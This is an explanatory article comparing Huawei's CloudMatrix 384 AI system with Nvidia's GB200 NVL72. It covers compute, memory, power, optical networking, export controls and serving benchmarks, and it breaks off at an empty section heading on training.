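# SemiAnalysis's comparison of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72

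## What SemiAnalysis claimed and how it compared the two systems

The CloudMatrix 384 is an AI computer built by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, that joins 384 of its Ascend 910C processors into one system. Its closest American counterpart in 2025 was the GB200 NVL72, which has 72 much faster processors and is made by Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips. Companies use machines like these to train large AI models and run them for users, work that is too big for a single chip.

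SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, published a comparison of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 on 16 April 2025. Patel, Nishball, Xie and five co-authors (2025) concluded in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Huawei's machine beat Nvidia's on total computing speed and memory but drew about four times as much electricity. They considered this acceptable in China, which in their view was short of chips but not of power. Technology news sites repeated the figures within days.

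SemiAnalysis is a research firm, not a testing laboratory. It describes its method as primary research on the supply chain, which means tracking factories, data centres and shipments, and it offers data models and consulting alongside its newsletter. Its founder and chief analyst, Dylan Patel, ran it alone in 2020 and has since built a team, according to the firm's profile page, *Dylan Patel*.

### The two machines

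The GB200 NVL72 fits in one liquid-cooled rack. Nvidia lists it with 72 Blackwell GPUs, the processors that do the AI arithmetic, and 36 Grace CPUs, general-purpose processors that manage the work and supply the GPUs with data.

Huawei's machine fills 16 racks. Twelve hold the Ascend chips, 32 to a rack, and the other four hold the switches that connect them. Two months after the SemiAnalysis report, engineers from Huawei and the company SiliconFlow described the hardware in more detail in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They count 48 nodes with eight Ascends and four CPUs each, which makes 192 CPUs in all. They call the chip simply the Ascend 910. It has two identical dies, or pieces of silicon, in one package with eight stacks of memory.

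### What the terms mean

Chipmakers state computing speed in floating-point operations per second, where one operation is an addition or a multiplication. One TFLOPS is a trillion operations per second, and one PFLOPS is a thousand trillion. The speed depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. SemiAnalysis used BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, for its headline comparison. Nvidia's chips run faster in shorter formats, as heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* pointed out at the time.

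SemiAnalysis compared the two systems on dense BF16 compute, crediting Huawei's with 300 PFLOPS and Nvidia's with 180. Nvidia's product page lists 360 PFLOPS for the GB200 NVL72, but that figure assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip doubles its nominal speed by skipping zeros in suitably arranged data. Most models do not meet that condition, so the dense figure is fairer. Huawei's lead in compute depends on using it, because Nvidia's sparse figure is higher than Huawei's 300.

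The comparison covers both the capacity and the bandwidth of each system's memory. Both systems use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor in the same package. Its capacity, in terabytes, limits how large a model the system can hold and how many users' conversations it can store at once. Its bandwidth, in terabytes per second, is the rate at which the processors can read it. A language model has to read a great deal of memory to generate each new piece of text, so bandwidth often limits its speed, and the arithmetic units are idle while they wait for data.

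A scale-up network connects the chips within one system so tightly that software can treat them almost as a single processor, while a slower scale-out network connects that system to others. A Blackwell GPU can send 7,200 gigabits per second to the other GPUs in its rack and 400 outside it. For an Ascend 910C, the figures are 2,800 and 400. SemiAnalysis compared whole systems because a model that needs constant traffic between chips runs best inside one scale-up network, and Huawei's connects 384 chips while Nvidia's connects 72.

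### The comparison and the arithmetic behind it

Tom's Hardware reproduced the comparison in detail in *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. The bandwidth figures for the two networks count traffic in one direction only.

| Measure | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors in one scale-up network | 384 | 72 | 5.3 times |
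| Dense BF16 compute | 300 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS | 1.7 times |
| HBM capacity | 49.2 TB | 13.8 TB | 3.6 times |
| HBM bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 times |
| Scale-up bandwidth | 1,075 Tb/s | 518 Tb/s | 2.1 times |
| Scale-out bandwidth | 154 Tb/s | 29 Tb/s | 5.3 times |
| All-in power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 times |
| Power per unit of compute | 1.87 W per TFLOPS | 0.81 W per TFLOPS | 2.3 times |
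| Power per unit of memory bandwidth | 455 W per TB/s | 252 W per TB/s | 1.8 times |
| Power per unit of memory capacity | 11.4 kW per TB | 10.5 kW per TB | 1.1 times |

Anyone can rebuild the totals for compute, memory and networking, because each is the specification of one chip multiplied by the number of chips. An Ascend 910C does 780 TFLOPS, and 384 of them do 299,520, or 300 PFLOPS. A Blackwell GPU does 2,500 TFLOPS, and 72 of them do 180,000, or 180 PFLOPS. Huawei's chip therefore has 31 percent of the speed of Nvidia's, a little under a third. Huawei uses 5.33 times as many, and 5.33 times 0.312 is 1.66. The same multiplication gives the other ratios:

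| Per chip | Ascend 910C | Blackwell GPU | Ascend as a fraction of Blackwell | Fraction times 5.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense BF16 compute | 780 TFLOPS | 2,500 TFLOPS | 0.31 | 1.7 |
| HBM capacity | 128 GB | 192 GB | 0.67 | 3.6 |
| HBM bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 8.0 TB/s | 0.40 | 2.1 |
| Scale-up bandwidth | 2,800 Gb/s | 7,200 Gb/s | 0.39 | 2.1 |
| Share of all-in power | 1.46 kW | 2.01 kW | 0.72 | 3.9 |

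Nvidia's chip outperforms Huawei's on every measure here, but Huawei's system has higher total performance because it uses 384 chips to Nvidia's 72. With that many chips, Huawei would have the larger total using any chip more than about 19 percent as fast as a Blackwell. The engineering challenge is making 384 chips work together, which Huawei does with optical links that use 6,912 transceivers by SemiAnalysis's count.

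Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei's 300 PFLOPS is "almost double" Nvidia's figure, but it is about 67 percent higher. Tom's Hardware reported it as 166 percent higher, apparently because it read the ratio of 1.66 as an increase. Nvidia also lists slightly less memory for its rack than SemiAnalysis does, 13.4 TB, because only 186 of the 192 GB on each GPU are usable. With Nvidia's figure, Huawei's system has 3.7 times as much memory, rather than 3.6.

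All the speeds are peaks, which the hardware would reach only if a program kept every arithmetic unit busy at every moment, and no real program does.

### What the power figures mean

All-in power is the power drawn by the complete system, including the parts that do no AI computation. In Huawei's system, those parts include the four racks of switches and the optics.

The CloudMatrix 384 draws 559 kW, 3.9 times the GB200 NVL72's 145 kW. But it also has 1.67 times the compute, so a fairer measure of efficiency is power per operation, which is 2.3 times as high for the Huawei system. Per terabyte of HBM, the two systems are nearly level, at 11.4 kW for the CloudMatrix and 10.5 kW for the NVL72, because Huawei attached a lot of memory to rather slow processors. The factor of 2.3 therefore overstates the disadvantage for a buyer whose work depends more on memory than on arithmetic.

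Matching the 180 PFLOPS of one Nvidia rack would take about 231 Ascends at 780 TFLOPS each, or 60 percent of a CloudMatrix 384. If power falls in proportion to the number of chips, they would draw about 335 kW, which is 60 percent of the full system's 559 kW. The Nvidia rack uses 72 GPUs and 145 kW. For equal peak speed, the Huawei buyer therefore needs 3.2 times as many chips and another 190 kW, but also gets about 29.6 TB of memory, roughly twice what the Nvidia rack has. A real system of 231 Ascends might use somewhat more or less power, depending on how many switches it could leave out.

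Two GB200 NVL72 racks have 360 PFLOPS and draw 290 kW, which is more compute than one CloudMatrix 384 for about half the electricity. They would still have less memory (27.6 TB against 49.2 TB), and they would be two separate scale-up networks with a slower connection between them. "Beats Nvidia" therefore refers to a comparison of one system with one system. It matters in practice only to the extent that the larger scale-up network is useful or the buyer cannot get a second Nvidia rack, or any at all.

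### Estimates in more than one version

The power figures are SemiAnalysis's estimates, not measurements. The firm shares its breakdown of Huawei's power budget only with paying subscribers, so other readers cannot check which parts account for the 559 kW. In July, SiliconANGLE (2025) attributed the number to Huawei itself. But it matches SemiAnalysis's April estimate to the kilowatt, so it more likely came from SemiAnalysis than from a second source.

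The ratios also changed. Tom's Hardware printed 3.9 times the power and 2.3 times the power per operation. A copy of the SemiAnalysis page stored in February 2026 has 4.1 and 2.5 instead, and its subtitle has 2.6.

The lower pair almost certainly came first. Wccftech's *Huawei's Ascend 910C AI Chip Cluster "CloudMatrix" To Outperform NVIDIA's "Blackwell" GB200* (2025) is dated 16 April, the same day as the report, and gives 3.9. The higher pair appeared soon afterwards. The Decoder's *China's AI strategy* gives 4.1 and 2.5, and describes Huawei's receipt of samples of its next chip in May 2025 as still to come. SemiAnalysis seems to have revised its page within a few weeks.

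The revision must have concerned power, because the compute and memory figures did not change. Dividing a power ratio of 4.1 by the compute and memory ratios gives the other numbers on the stored page, which are 2.5 per operation, 1.9 per unit of memory bandwidth and 1.2 per unit of capacity. SemiAnalysis either raised its estimate for Huawei to about 595 kW or lowered its estimate for Nvidia to about 136 kW. The second is more likely. SemiAnalysis' later specification page, *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, puts all-in power at 1.87 kW per GPU, including a share of the host CPU, network cards and cooling, which comes to 135 kW for 72 GPUs. Elsewhere, SemiAnalysis put a two-rack version with the same 72 GPUs at 132 kW. This evidence is only suggestive, since the firm's public text does not explain the change. The 2.6 in the subtitle fits neither set of figures, because it would require Huawei's system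 to draw about 4.3 times the power of Nvidia's.

In every version, Huawei's machine needs between 2.3 and 2.6 times as much electricity per operation as Nvidia's. The April figures of 559 and 145 kW have the advantage of both being public.

### The argument built on the comparison

Chinese customers could not choose freely between the two machines, because US export controls barred Nvidia from selling them the GB200 NVL72 in 2025 and a later relaxation did not cover it. Under the rule of 15 January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), US officials consider licences for China case by case only for chips below 21,000 points of "total processing performance" (roughly a chip's speed in TFLOPS multiplied by the number of bits in the format) and below 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth. A Blackwell GPU in the GB200 exceeds both limits, with 40,000 points (2,500 TFLOPS times 16 bits) and 8,000 GB/s. Chinese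 firms could still rent such chips in data centres abroad, but the US Commerce Department moved to close that route in November 2026, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026).

Patel and colleagues based their thesis on the fact that these customers could only choose between the CloudMatrix 384 and other machines they could lawfully buy. They judged Huawei's chips to be a generation behind the best American ones, but its scale-up network to be "arguably a generation ahead" of anything Nvidia or AMD then sold. They saw the advantage at the system level, in the networking, optics and software. They also thought the design suited China particularly well, because China makes its own networking equipment and has the software to keep a large network from failing. They expected Huawei to build larger systems as its chip supply improved.

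SemiAnalysis also argued that Huawei relied on foreign suppliers, a point that much of the press coverage gave less room. Wccftech took the report to show that China no longer depended on anyone else for computing power, then noted further down that the supply chain ran through foreign firms. Huawei designs the Ascend 910C in China, but Patel and colleagues called it a misconception that the chip is made there. The finished wafers came mostly from TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, although US sanctions barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. By SemiAnalysis's account, Huawei got around the ban by buying about $500 million worth of wafers through another company, Sophgo. SMIC, the largest Chinese contract manufacturer, could also make the chip, using machines from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. But every Ascend 910B and 910C that the US government, the analysis firm TechInsights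 and others had obtained contained TSMC silicon.

The memory came from South Korea, and SemiAnalysis named Samsung as the main supplier. It said Huawei stockpiled Samsung's HBM before the United States restricted exports, then obtained more through intermediaries. The restriction covered memory sold on its own, so the intermediaries mounted the HBM next to a cheap logic chip and shipped the package to China, where buyers could unsolder the memory and use it. Samsung told Wccftech that it strictly complies with US export regulations. SemiAnalysis wanted Washington to act on the memory, the manufacturing tools and their servicing, and the chemicals, because it judged that SMIC could otherwise greatly increase its output of Ascend chips.

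## How 384 chips are joined by optical links

Nvidia can connect 72 GPUs with copper because they all sit in one rack. Fast electrical signals weaken and blur along a cable, so the cables have to be short. In *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*, a report for the Chinese technology site IT168, 陶 (2026) puts the limit for Nvidia's links at about one metre. *NVLink Fusion* (2025), a set of Nvidia slides, describes the rack as a "fully copper domain". Eighteen trays hold four GPUs each, and nine more hold two switch chips each. Every GPU has a link to each of the 18 switch chips, so it can reach any other GPU through a single switch.

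Huawei's machine takes up 16 racks, with the switches in the middle of the row, so many of the cables run several metres. Light loses almost no energy in a glass fibre over that distance. An optical link uses energy mainly in its transceivers, the modules at each end that turn electrical signals into light and back. Doubleword's *NVLink, NVSwitch, and all that* estimates that a plain copper link uses about 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit, while pluggable optics use 16 to 22 whatever the distance. By these figures, which it calls fuzzy, optics use at least four times as much energy as copper.

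Huawei used linear pluggable transceivers for the optical links. An ordinary transceiver contains a digital signal processor, a small chip that cleans up the signal and corrects its timing. A linear one leaves that chip out and only amplifies the signal, so the switch or processor it plugs into has to make those corrections. This saves power and slightly reduces delay, but the link tolerates less distortion.

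### The path from chip to chip

Zuo and colleagues described the scale-up network, which Huawei calls the Unified Bus, in June 2025. It has two tiers of switches.

Each Ascend die has seven links into the network at 224 Gb/s each. A chip has two dies, so it can send 3,136 Gb/s, or 392 GB/s. The circuit board of each eight-chip node also carries seven first-tier switch chips. Each switch chip receives 448 GB/s from the node's Ascends and has 16 links of 28 GB/s out of the node, for the same total.

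The switch racks hold 112 second-tier switch chips, which Huawei divides into seven "sub-planes" of 16. Each of a node's seven switches belongs to a different sub-plane and has one link to every second-tier chip in that sub-plane. Data sent to another node therefore passes through a switch on the sender's board, one in the switch racks and one on the receiver's board.

Huawei calls the network non-blocking, and the port counts bear this out:

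- Links leaving the nodes: 48 nodes × 7 switches × 16 links = 5,376
- Ports on the second tier: 7 sub-planes × 16 switches × 48 ports = 5,376

Every link has a port, and the links out of a node can carry as much data as its eight Ascend chips can send. All 384 chips could therefore send data to other nodes at full speed without exceeding the capacity of the network between them. Data could still queue if many chips sent it to the same chip.

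Each second-tier switch chip has 48 ports and needs one for each node, so this design is limited to 48 nodes. A bigger system would need larger switches or a third tier. Zuo and colleagues found that, within that limit, making the system larger does not raise the cost of switches per Ascend. Systems of 192, 288 and 384 chips all use every port, whereas one of 256 would leave 11 percent of its switch capacity idle.

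Huawei's paper describes a switched network, not the fully optical mesh reported by Tom's Hardware. In this network, each chip connects first to a switch on its own board. Patel and colleagues advertised the design as "100% Optics, 0% Copper", which is true of the cables between the nodes and the switch racks but not of the connections on the boards.

### Speed within and between nodes

A scale-up network is most useful when software can ignore where a chip sits. Zuo and colleagues reported that bandwidth between nodes is less than 3 percent lower than within a node, and that latency, the delay before data arrives, is less than a microsecond longer. They measured a drop in bandwidth from 167 to 164 GB/s and a rise in latency from 1.2 to 1.9 microseconds.

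In a later test, Hu, Qin and colleagues (2026), from Peking University, Huawei and other institutions, found a larger gap. They report in *StrataCL* that bandwidth was 170 GB/s and delay was 0.7 microseconds within a node. Between nodes, bandwidth was 12 percent lower, at 150 GB/s, and delay was 1.4 microseconds longer, at 2.1 microseconds. The two teams may have timed different kinds of transfer. Hu and colleagues also found that the gap matters in practice, because the processor cores that handle transfers between nodes finish late and hold up the rest.

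Performance also drops when many chips communicate at once. Zuo and colleagues tested the step in which a mixture-of-experts model sends each piece of text to the specialised sub-networks, or experts, that will process it. The bandwidth for each die fell from 71 GB/s with 8 dies taking part to 54 GB/s with 256, which they described as an unresolved bottleneck in their implementation. Software can recover some of the loss. A new communication library by Hu and colleagues raised bandwidth by up to 1.6 times for common exchanges among groups of chips, on the same hardware. Communication also uses processing capacity, because a die needed 24 of its 48 vector cores, which handle work other than large matrix multiplications, to reach 95 percent of peak bandwidth.

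### Counting the transceivers

SemiAnalysis counted 6,912 transceivers in the whole system, or 18 per chip, but also gave a figure of 14 per chip. The 14 are probably for the scale-up network (5,376 in total), with the other four per chip for the scale-out network (1,536 in total). Architects' Tech Alliance's *Can Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 Outpace Nvidia's GB200?* gives this split, but it is a republished summary with some obvious errors, so the numbers need checking against Huawei's own link speeds.

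The 5,376 links between the two tiers have 10,752 ends. The figure of 224 Gb/s per link is probably the raw signalling rate, in which case one 400G module (nominally 400 Gb/s) can serve two links. Huawei would then need 5,376 modules, or 14 per chip, with seven on the nodes and seven on the second-tier switches.

In the scale-out network, each chip has 400 Gb/s of bandwidth. The link from a chip to a switch uses two modules, one at each end. Architects' Tech Alliance describes a second layer of switches above the first, and a link of the same speed between the layers uses two more modules. That makes four modules per chip, or 1,536 for all 384 chips, which brings the total to 6,912.

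Tom's Hardware wrote that the modules were 800G, but its own table points to 400G. At 400 Gb/s each, the 5,376 scale-up modules have a combined speed of 2,150,400 Gb/s. Data passes through two modules between tiers, so the network can carry half of that, or 1,075,200 Gb/s, which is exactly the total scale-up bandwidth that Tom's Hardware printed. With 800G modules, the total would be twice as high.

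### Bandwidth per chip and per unit of compute

By SemiAnalysis's figures, Huawei's chip has 39 percent of the scale-up bandwidth of Nvidia's, but only 31 percent of the computing speed. Relative to the arithmetic it can do, it is therefore the better connected of the two:

| Scale-up bandwidth, one direction | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Per chip | 2,800 Gb/s | 7,200 Gb/s |
| Per PFLOPS of dense BF16 compute | 3,590 Gb/s | 2,880 Gb/s |
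| As a share of the chip's memory bandwidth | 10.9% | 11.3% |

Huawei's system has 25 percent more network bandwidth per PFLOPS than Nvidia's, or 40 percent more using the 3,136 Gb/s per chip given in Huawei's own paper. If both systems came equally close to their peak compute, a program that exchanges a fixed amount of data per operation would spend a smaller share of its time waiting for the network on Huawei's. For work limited by memory bandwidth, the two are almost equal, because they have nearly the same ratio of network bandwidth to memory bandwidth.

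### What the optics cost

In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar machine, the DGX H100 NVL256 "Ranger", which would have joined 256 GPUs of an earlier generation through optical links and two tiers of switches. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia never put it into production because all the transceivers and the second tier of switches used too much power and made the machine unreliable and too expensive.

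A second tier of switches is expensive even without optics. *AI Rack Tutorial* (2025), from the chip design conference Hot Chips, gives an example in which adding a second tier triples the number of switches. Half the capacity of each first-tier switch has to connect to the second tier, so the first tier needs twice as many switches, and the second tier needs as many as the original design had in total. Huawei's machine has 448 switch chips, 336 on its boards and 112 in the switch racks, while Nvidia's has 18. Each Nvidia chip has much more capacity, though, handling 7.2 TB/s in both directions combined, compared with about 2.7 TB/s for each of Huawei's second-tier chips.

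The large number of transceivers reduces reliability. If a transceiver lasted 100 years on average, a system with 6,912 of them would still lose one about every five days. The seven sub-planes should leave other routes open after a failure, but the software has to detect it and redirect the traffic.

The modules themselves can be inexpensive. Architects' Tech Alliance estimates that they cost under $200 each, or less than $1.4 million for the whole system.

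A later Huawei announcement allows a rough upper estimate of how much of the CloudMatrix 384's power goes to the optics. In September 2026, Huawei presented a system of 4,096 Ascend 960 chips with a new optical unit called Hi-ONE. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reported that 5,500 of these units replace 40,000 pluggable 800G modules and save more than 550 kW. The saving is about 14 W for each module replaced.

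The reference page *ascend 910*, which cites the Huawei keynote, gives 48,000 modules instead. This fits better, because 5,500 units at 7.2 Tb/s have about the same total speed as 49,500 modules at 0.8 Tb/s. The saving would then be 11.5 W per module. Applied to the 6,912 modules in the CloudMatrix 384, the possible values give these results:

| Assumed power per module | All 6,912 modules | Share of 559 kW |
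|---|---|---|
| 14 W (saving spread over 40,000 modules) | 95 kW | 17% |
| 11.5 W (saving spread over 48,000 modules) | 79 kW | 14% |
| 6.5 W (Architects' Tech Alliance, for a linear 400G module) | 45 kW | 8% |

The first two rows are probably too high because the old modules were twice as fast as those in the CloudMatrix 384. Those modules must have drawn somewhat more than 14 or 11.5 W each, though, since the savings are net of what the Hi-ONE units use. The 6.5 W figure is for the right type of module, but its source is weak. None of the rows includes the switch chips.

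Optics account for less than half of Huawei's power disadvantage, even at the highest estimate of 95 kW. Without them, the CloudMatrix 384 would draw 464 kW, or 1.55 W per TFLOPS. That is 1.9 times Nvidia's figure, compared with 2.3 times for the complete system. The processors are the more likely cause of the rest, since Huawei's are made with an older, 7-nanometre-class process.

### How Huawei changed the design

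Huawei kept the large scale-up network in its next systems but used pluggable optics more sparingly. Zuo and colleagues called the CloudMatrix network a precursor to UB-Mesh, another Huawei design. *UB-Mesh* (2025) proposes direct links between neighbouring chips, first on a board, then within a rack and then between racks, rather than long routes through switches. The short links can be electrical.

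The Atlas 950, which Huawei showed publicly as a working machine in the summer of 2026, follows part of this approach. It puts 64 chips in a cabinet, twice as many as the CloudMatrix 384. According to 陶, the links inside the cabinet are electrical and those between cabinets are optical. The system also has optical circuit switches, which direct light from one fibre to another without converting the signal to electrical form and back.

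The full version of the Atlas 950 has 8,192 chips in 128 compute cabinets, plus 32 cabinets for communications, according to *ascend 910*. The machine on show had 1,024 chips. Each chip has up to 2,016 GB/s of total bandwidth, or 8,064 Gb/s in each direction, which is more than a Blackwell GPU has. The fastest version of the chip reaches 547 TFLOPS in BF16, compared with 780 for an Ascend 910C. If all its ports serve the scale-up network, the Atlas 950 has about 14,700 Gb/s per PFLOPS, four times as much as the CloudMatrix 384. Huawei thus went further in the direction SemiAnalysis had identified, toward more network bandwidth per unit of compute.

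The Ascend 960 system uses near-packaged optics called Hi-ONE units, which sit on the circuit board beside the chips they serve, whereas pluggable modules sit at the edge of the board. The electrical signal therefore travels a shorter distance and needs less power. One unit does the work of nine 800G modules, so there are also far fewer parts to fail. Huawei expects the system to be available 99.8 percent of the time, which allows about 18 hours of downtime a year. It plans to release the first Ascend 960 chips in early 2027, so nobody outside the company has yet been able to test that figure in regular use.

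## Whether the advantage on paper appears in real work

Six weeks after the SemiAnalysis report, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, discussed the CloudMatrix in a Bloomberg interview. TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO says Huawei's new CloudMatrix AI cluster competes with Grace Blackwell* quotes him as saying that Huawei's technology was "probably comparable to an H200", Nvidia's best chip before Blackwell. He added that the CloudMatrix "scales up to even a larger system" than Grace Blackwell, the product family that includes the GB200 NVL72.

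Huang compared Huawei's chip with Nvidia's previous-generation H200, and compared Huawei's system with Nvidia's newest in size, not performance. The H200 comparison is generous to Huawei but roughly right. An Ascend 910C has 79 percent of the H200's computing speed (about 990 TFLOPS in dense BF16) and 67 percent of its memory bandwidth (4.8 TB/s).

Huang also had a reason to praise a competitor, because the stronger Huawei looks, the easier it is to argue that export restrictions only help Chinese suppliers. Nvidia expected the restrictions to cost it $8 billion in sales that quarter, and Huang spent much of an earnings call arguing for looser rules, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral. Earlier that month he had said that China would probably be a $50 billion market within two or three years (Fortune, 2025). By October he put Nvidia's share of that market at zero, down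 from 95 percent (Ma, 2025). His remarks are therefore weak evidence of how well the CloudMatrix performs.

### Which number format the work uses

Huawei's 1.7-fold lead in computing speed applies to BF16, a 16-bit format. Many AI programs now use shorter formats. For the Ascend, Zuo and colleagues list only 16-bit formats and INT8, an 8-bit integer format. Blackwell also supports FP8 and FP4, which are 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats.

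Nvidia gives two FP4 figures for the GB200 NVL72, 1,440 PFLOPS with sparsity and 720 without. For FP8 it lists only the sparse figure, 720, so the dense one is half that, 360.

The peak INT8 speed of Huawei's chip can be calculated from Huawei's own test results. Zuo and colleagues report 5,655 tokens per second for each chip in one test, and 3.76 tokens per second for each TFLOPS of peak speed. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) Dividing the first number by the second gives a peak of 1,504 TFLOPS, and their other results give almost the same. If INT8 runs twice as fast as BF16, the BF16 peak is 752 TFLOPS, 4 percent below SemiAnalysis's 780. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a paper on training software for the same Huawei hardware, uses a peak of about 353 TFLOPS, probably for one of the chip's two dies. That would make the peak 706 TFLOPS per chip and reduce Huawei's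 lead from 1.7 to 1.5 times.

The table uses 780 TFLOPS for BF16 and 1,504 for INT8. The last column divides SemiAnalysis's April power figures by the peak speeds.

| Formats compared | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei's speed relative to Nvidia's | Huawei's power per operation relative to Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 on both | 300 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS | 1.7 times | 2.3 times |
| INT8 on Huawei, FP8 on Nvidia | 578 PFLOPS | 360 PFLOPS | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
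| BF16 on Huawei, FP8 on Nvidia | 300 PFLOPS | 360 PFLOPS | 0.8 times | 4.6 times |
| INT8 on Huawei, FP4 on Nvidia | 578 PFLOPS | 720 PFLOPS | 0.8 times | 4.8 times |
| BF16 on Huawei, FP4 on Nvidia | 300 PFLOPS | 720 PFLOPS | 0.4 times | 9.3 times |

Huawei keeps its lead when both systems train in BF16 or serve a finished model in 8 bits. INT8 seems accurate enough for serving. Zuo and colleagues ran an INT8 version of DeepSeek-R1, a large language model from China, on 16 benchmarks and compared it with DeepSeek's own online service. The INT8 version's scores ranged from 0.7 points lower to 2.1 points higher.

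Nvidia takes the lead when a developer trains in FP8, as DeepSeek does, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026). INT8 is a poor substitute in training because the numbers vary over a much wider range than in a finished model, so an Ascend 910C would normally have to use BF16.

Nvidia also leads in serving if the model stays accurate in FP4. Such models were unusual in April 2025, but a year later DeepSeek released V4 with its experts in FP4 and its attention layers in FP8. SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracked V4's speed on several chips. On AMD's MI355X, engineers raised throughput more than 100-fold in about a month, and running the experts in FP4 instead of FP8 was one of the largest improvements.

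A shorter format also reduces the data that the chips have to read. At 8 bits per parameter, the CloudMatrix 384 can read 1,229 trillion parameters per second. The GB200 NVL72 can read 576 trillion at 8 bits but 1,152 trillion at 4 bits, which nearly cancels Huawei's advantage in memory bandwidth. An Ascend could store parameters in 4 bits too and expand them before each calculation, but that takes extra work and does not speed up the arithmetic.

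### Serving DeepSeek-R1

Zuo and colleagues published the most detailed test of the CloudMatrix 384 at work. They served the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 in INT8 on 256 of the system's 384 chips. They used 96 chips, in six groups of 16, to read users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic. The other 160 generated the answers token by token, which depends more on memory bandwidth.

They compared their results with published figures for two older Nvidia chips, the H100 and its version for China, the H800. The H100 results come from the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, and the H800 results from DeepSeek. Each cell gives tokens per second per chip, followed by tokens per second per TFLOPS of peak speed.

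| Stage | Ascend 910C | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts, normal operation | 5,655; 3.76 | 6,288; 3.18 | 4,026; 2.03 |
| Reading prompts, ideal or near-ideal balance | 6,688; 4.45 | 7,417; 3.75 | 7,839; 3.96 |
| Generating text | 1,943; 1.29 | 2,172; 1.10 | 2,325; 1.17 |

Huawei's abstract gives a speed of 6,688 tokens per second for reading prompts, but this is a projection that assumes the work divides perfectly among the model's experts. The measured speed was 5,655. When generating text, the system guesses one extra token at each step, and Zuo and colleagues' figure for that speed assumes that 70 percent of the guesses are right. The H100 test used the same assumption.

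The Ascend processes about 90 percent as many tokens as an H100, both when reading prompts and when generating text. It leads only per TFLOPS, because its peak speed is 24 percent lower. For reading prompts, that lead is a fair sign that the software uses the chip well. It means less for generating text, since the Ascend has almost as much memory bandwidth as the H100 (3.2 TB/s against 3.35). Per TB/s of bandwidth, the Ascend generates about 610 tokens per second and the H100 about 650.

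The test does not show whether a CloudMatrix 384 beats a GB200 NVL72, because it did not include the GB200. Huawei and its partner SiliconFlow also ran the Ascend tests themselves but took the Nvidia results from other people's set-ups. They divided throughput by peak compute rather than by power, and Huawei's system is weakest on power. Cunningham's later model of the hardware suggests that a 910C uses about three times as much energy per token as the GB300, the successor to the GB200.

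The test provides some evidence that the large scale-up network helps. Zuo and colleagues spread the model over 320 dies so that each held a single expert, which 72 GPUs could not do. Processing two batches at once, so that one computes while the other waits for data, raised the rate of text generation by only 6 to 9 percent, while SGLang's developers had reported a 35 percent gain on H100s. Zuo and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the CloudMatrix's faster network, which leaves less waiting time to fill. But the GB200 NVL72 also avoids much of the delay that the H100s incurred by communicating over a slower network between servers.

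Huawei later used the whole machine in its commercial cloud service. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes how Huawei deployed DeepSeek's models on all 768 dies, using 288 for the experts and 480 for attention. In its best configuration for generating text, the service reached 2,400 tokens per second per chip, 24 percent more than in the earlier test. Sending data to the experts and collecting the results still took at least a quarter of the time spent on the expert layers.

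Shan and colleagues found a similar benefit with Nvidia's systems. When DeepSeek V4 came out, a GB200 NVL72 achieved up to five times the throughput of B200 systems, which use the same type of GPU but connect only eight. This supports SemiAnalysis's view that the size of the scale-up network matters, but it does not show how much more a system gains by growing from 72 chips to 384.

Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia B300, the GPU in a GB300 rack, matches three to five Ascend chips at serving models. A CloudMatrix 384 has 5.3 chips for every GPU in a 72-GPU rack, so it would serve roughly 1.1 to 1.8 times as many tokens as a GB300 rack. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly gave a similar ratio in a leaked talk with investors, equating 16,000 Huawei chips with 4,000 of Nvidia's. By that ratio, a CloudMatrix 384 would match 96 Nvidia GPUs, or 1.3 racks, but Liang was probably referring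 to Huawei's newer Ascend 950.

### The claim of 60 percent of an H100

A much lower estimate of the chip's performance circulated in early 2025. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* attributed it to tests by DeepSeek researchers. The 60% figure applies only to inference, the running of finished models, and the article does not name the model, number format or software used in the tests.

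The 60 percent figure does not seem to come from a published test. TrendForce's *DeepSeek Reportedly Reveals Huawei's Ascend 910C Reaches 60% of NVIDIA H100's Inference* traces the reports to a Chinese outlet, AGI Hunt, and xpu.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* mentions DeepSeek reports that have since been deleted. Another Tom's Hardware article, by Matthew Connatser and reposted on ahanova.pages.dev, quotes an X post by Yuchen Jin, whom it describes as an AI industry figure and not as a DeepSeek employee. Jin said the figure came from developers' experience and added that hand-written code made the chip faster.

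Jin's qualification may explain why Huawei later reached 90 percent. The 910C has 76 to 79 percent of the H100's peak speed, depending on the format. It is plausible that software nobody has yet adapted to the chip would reach 60 percent, and that software Huawei's engineers tuned for one model would reach 90 percent.

### Training

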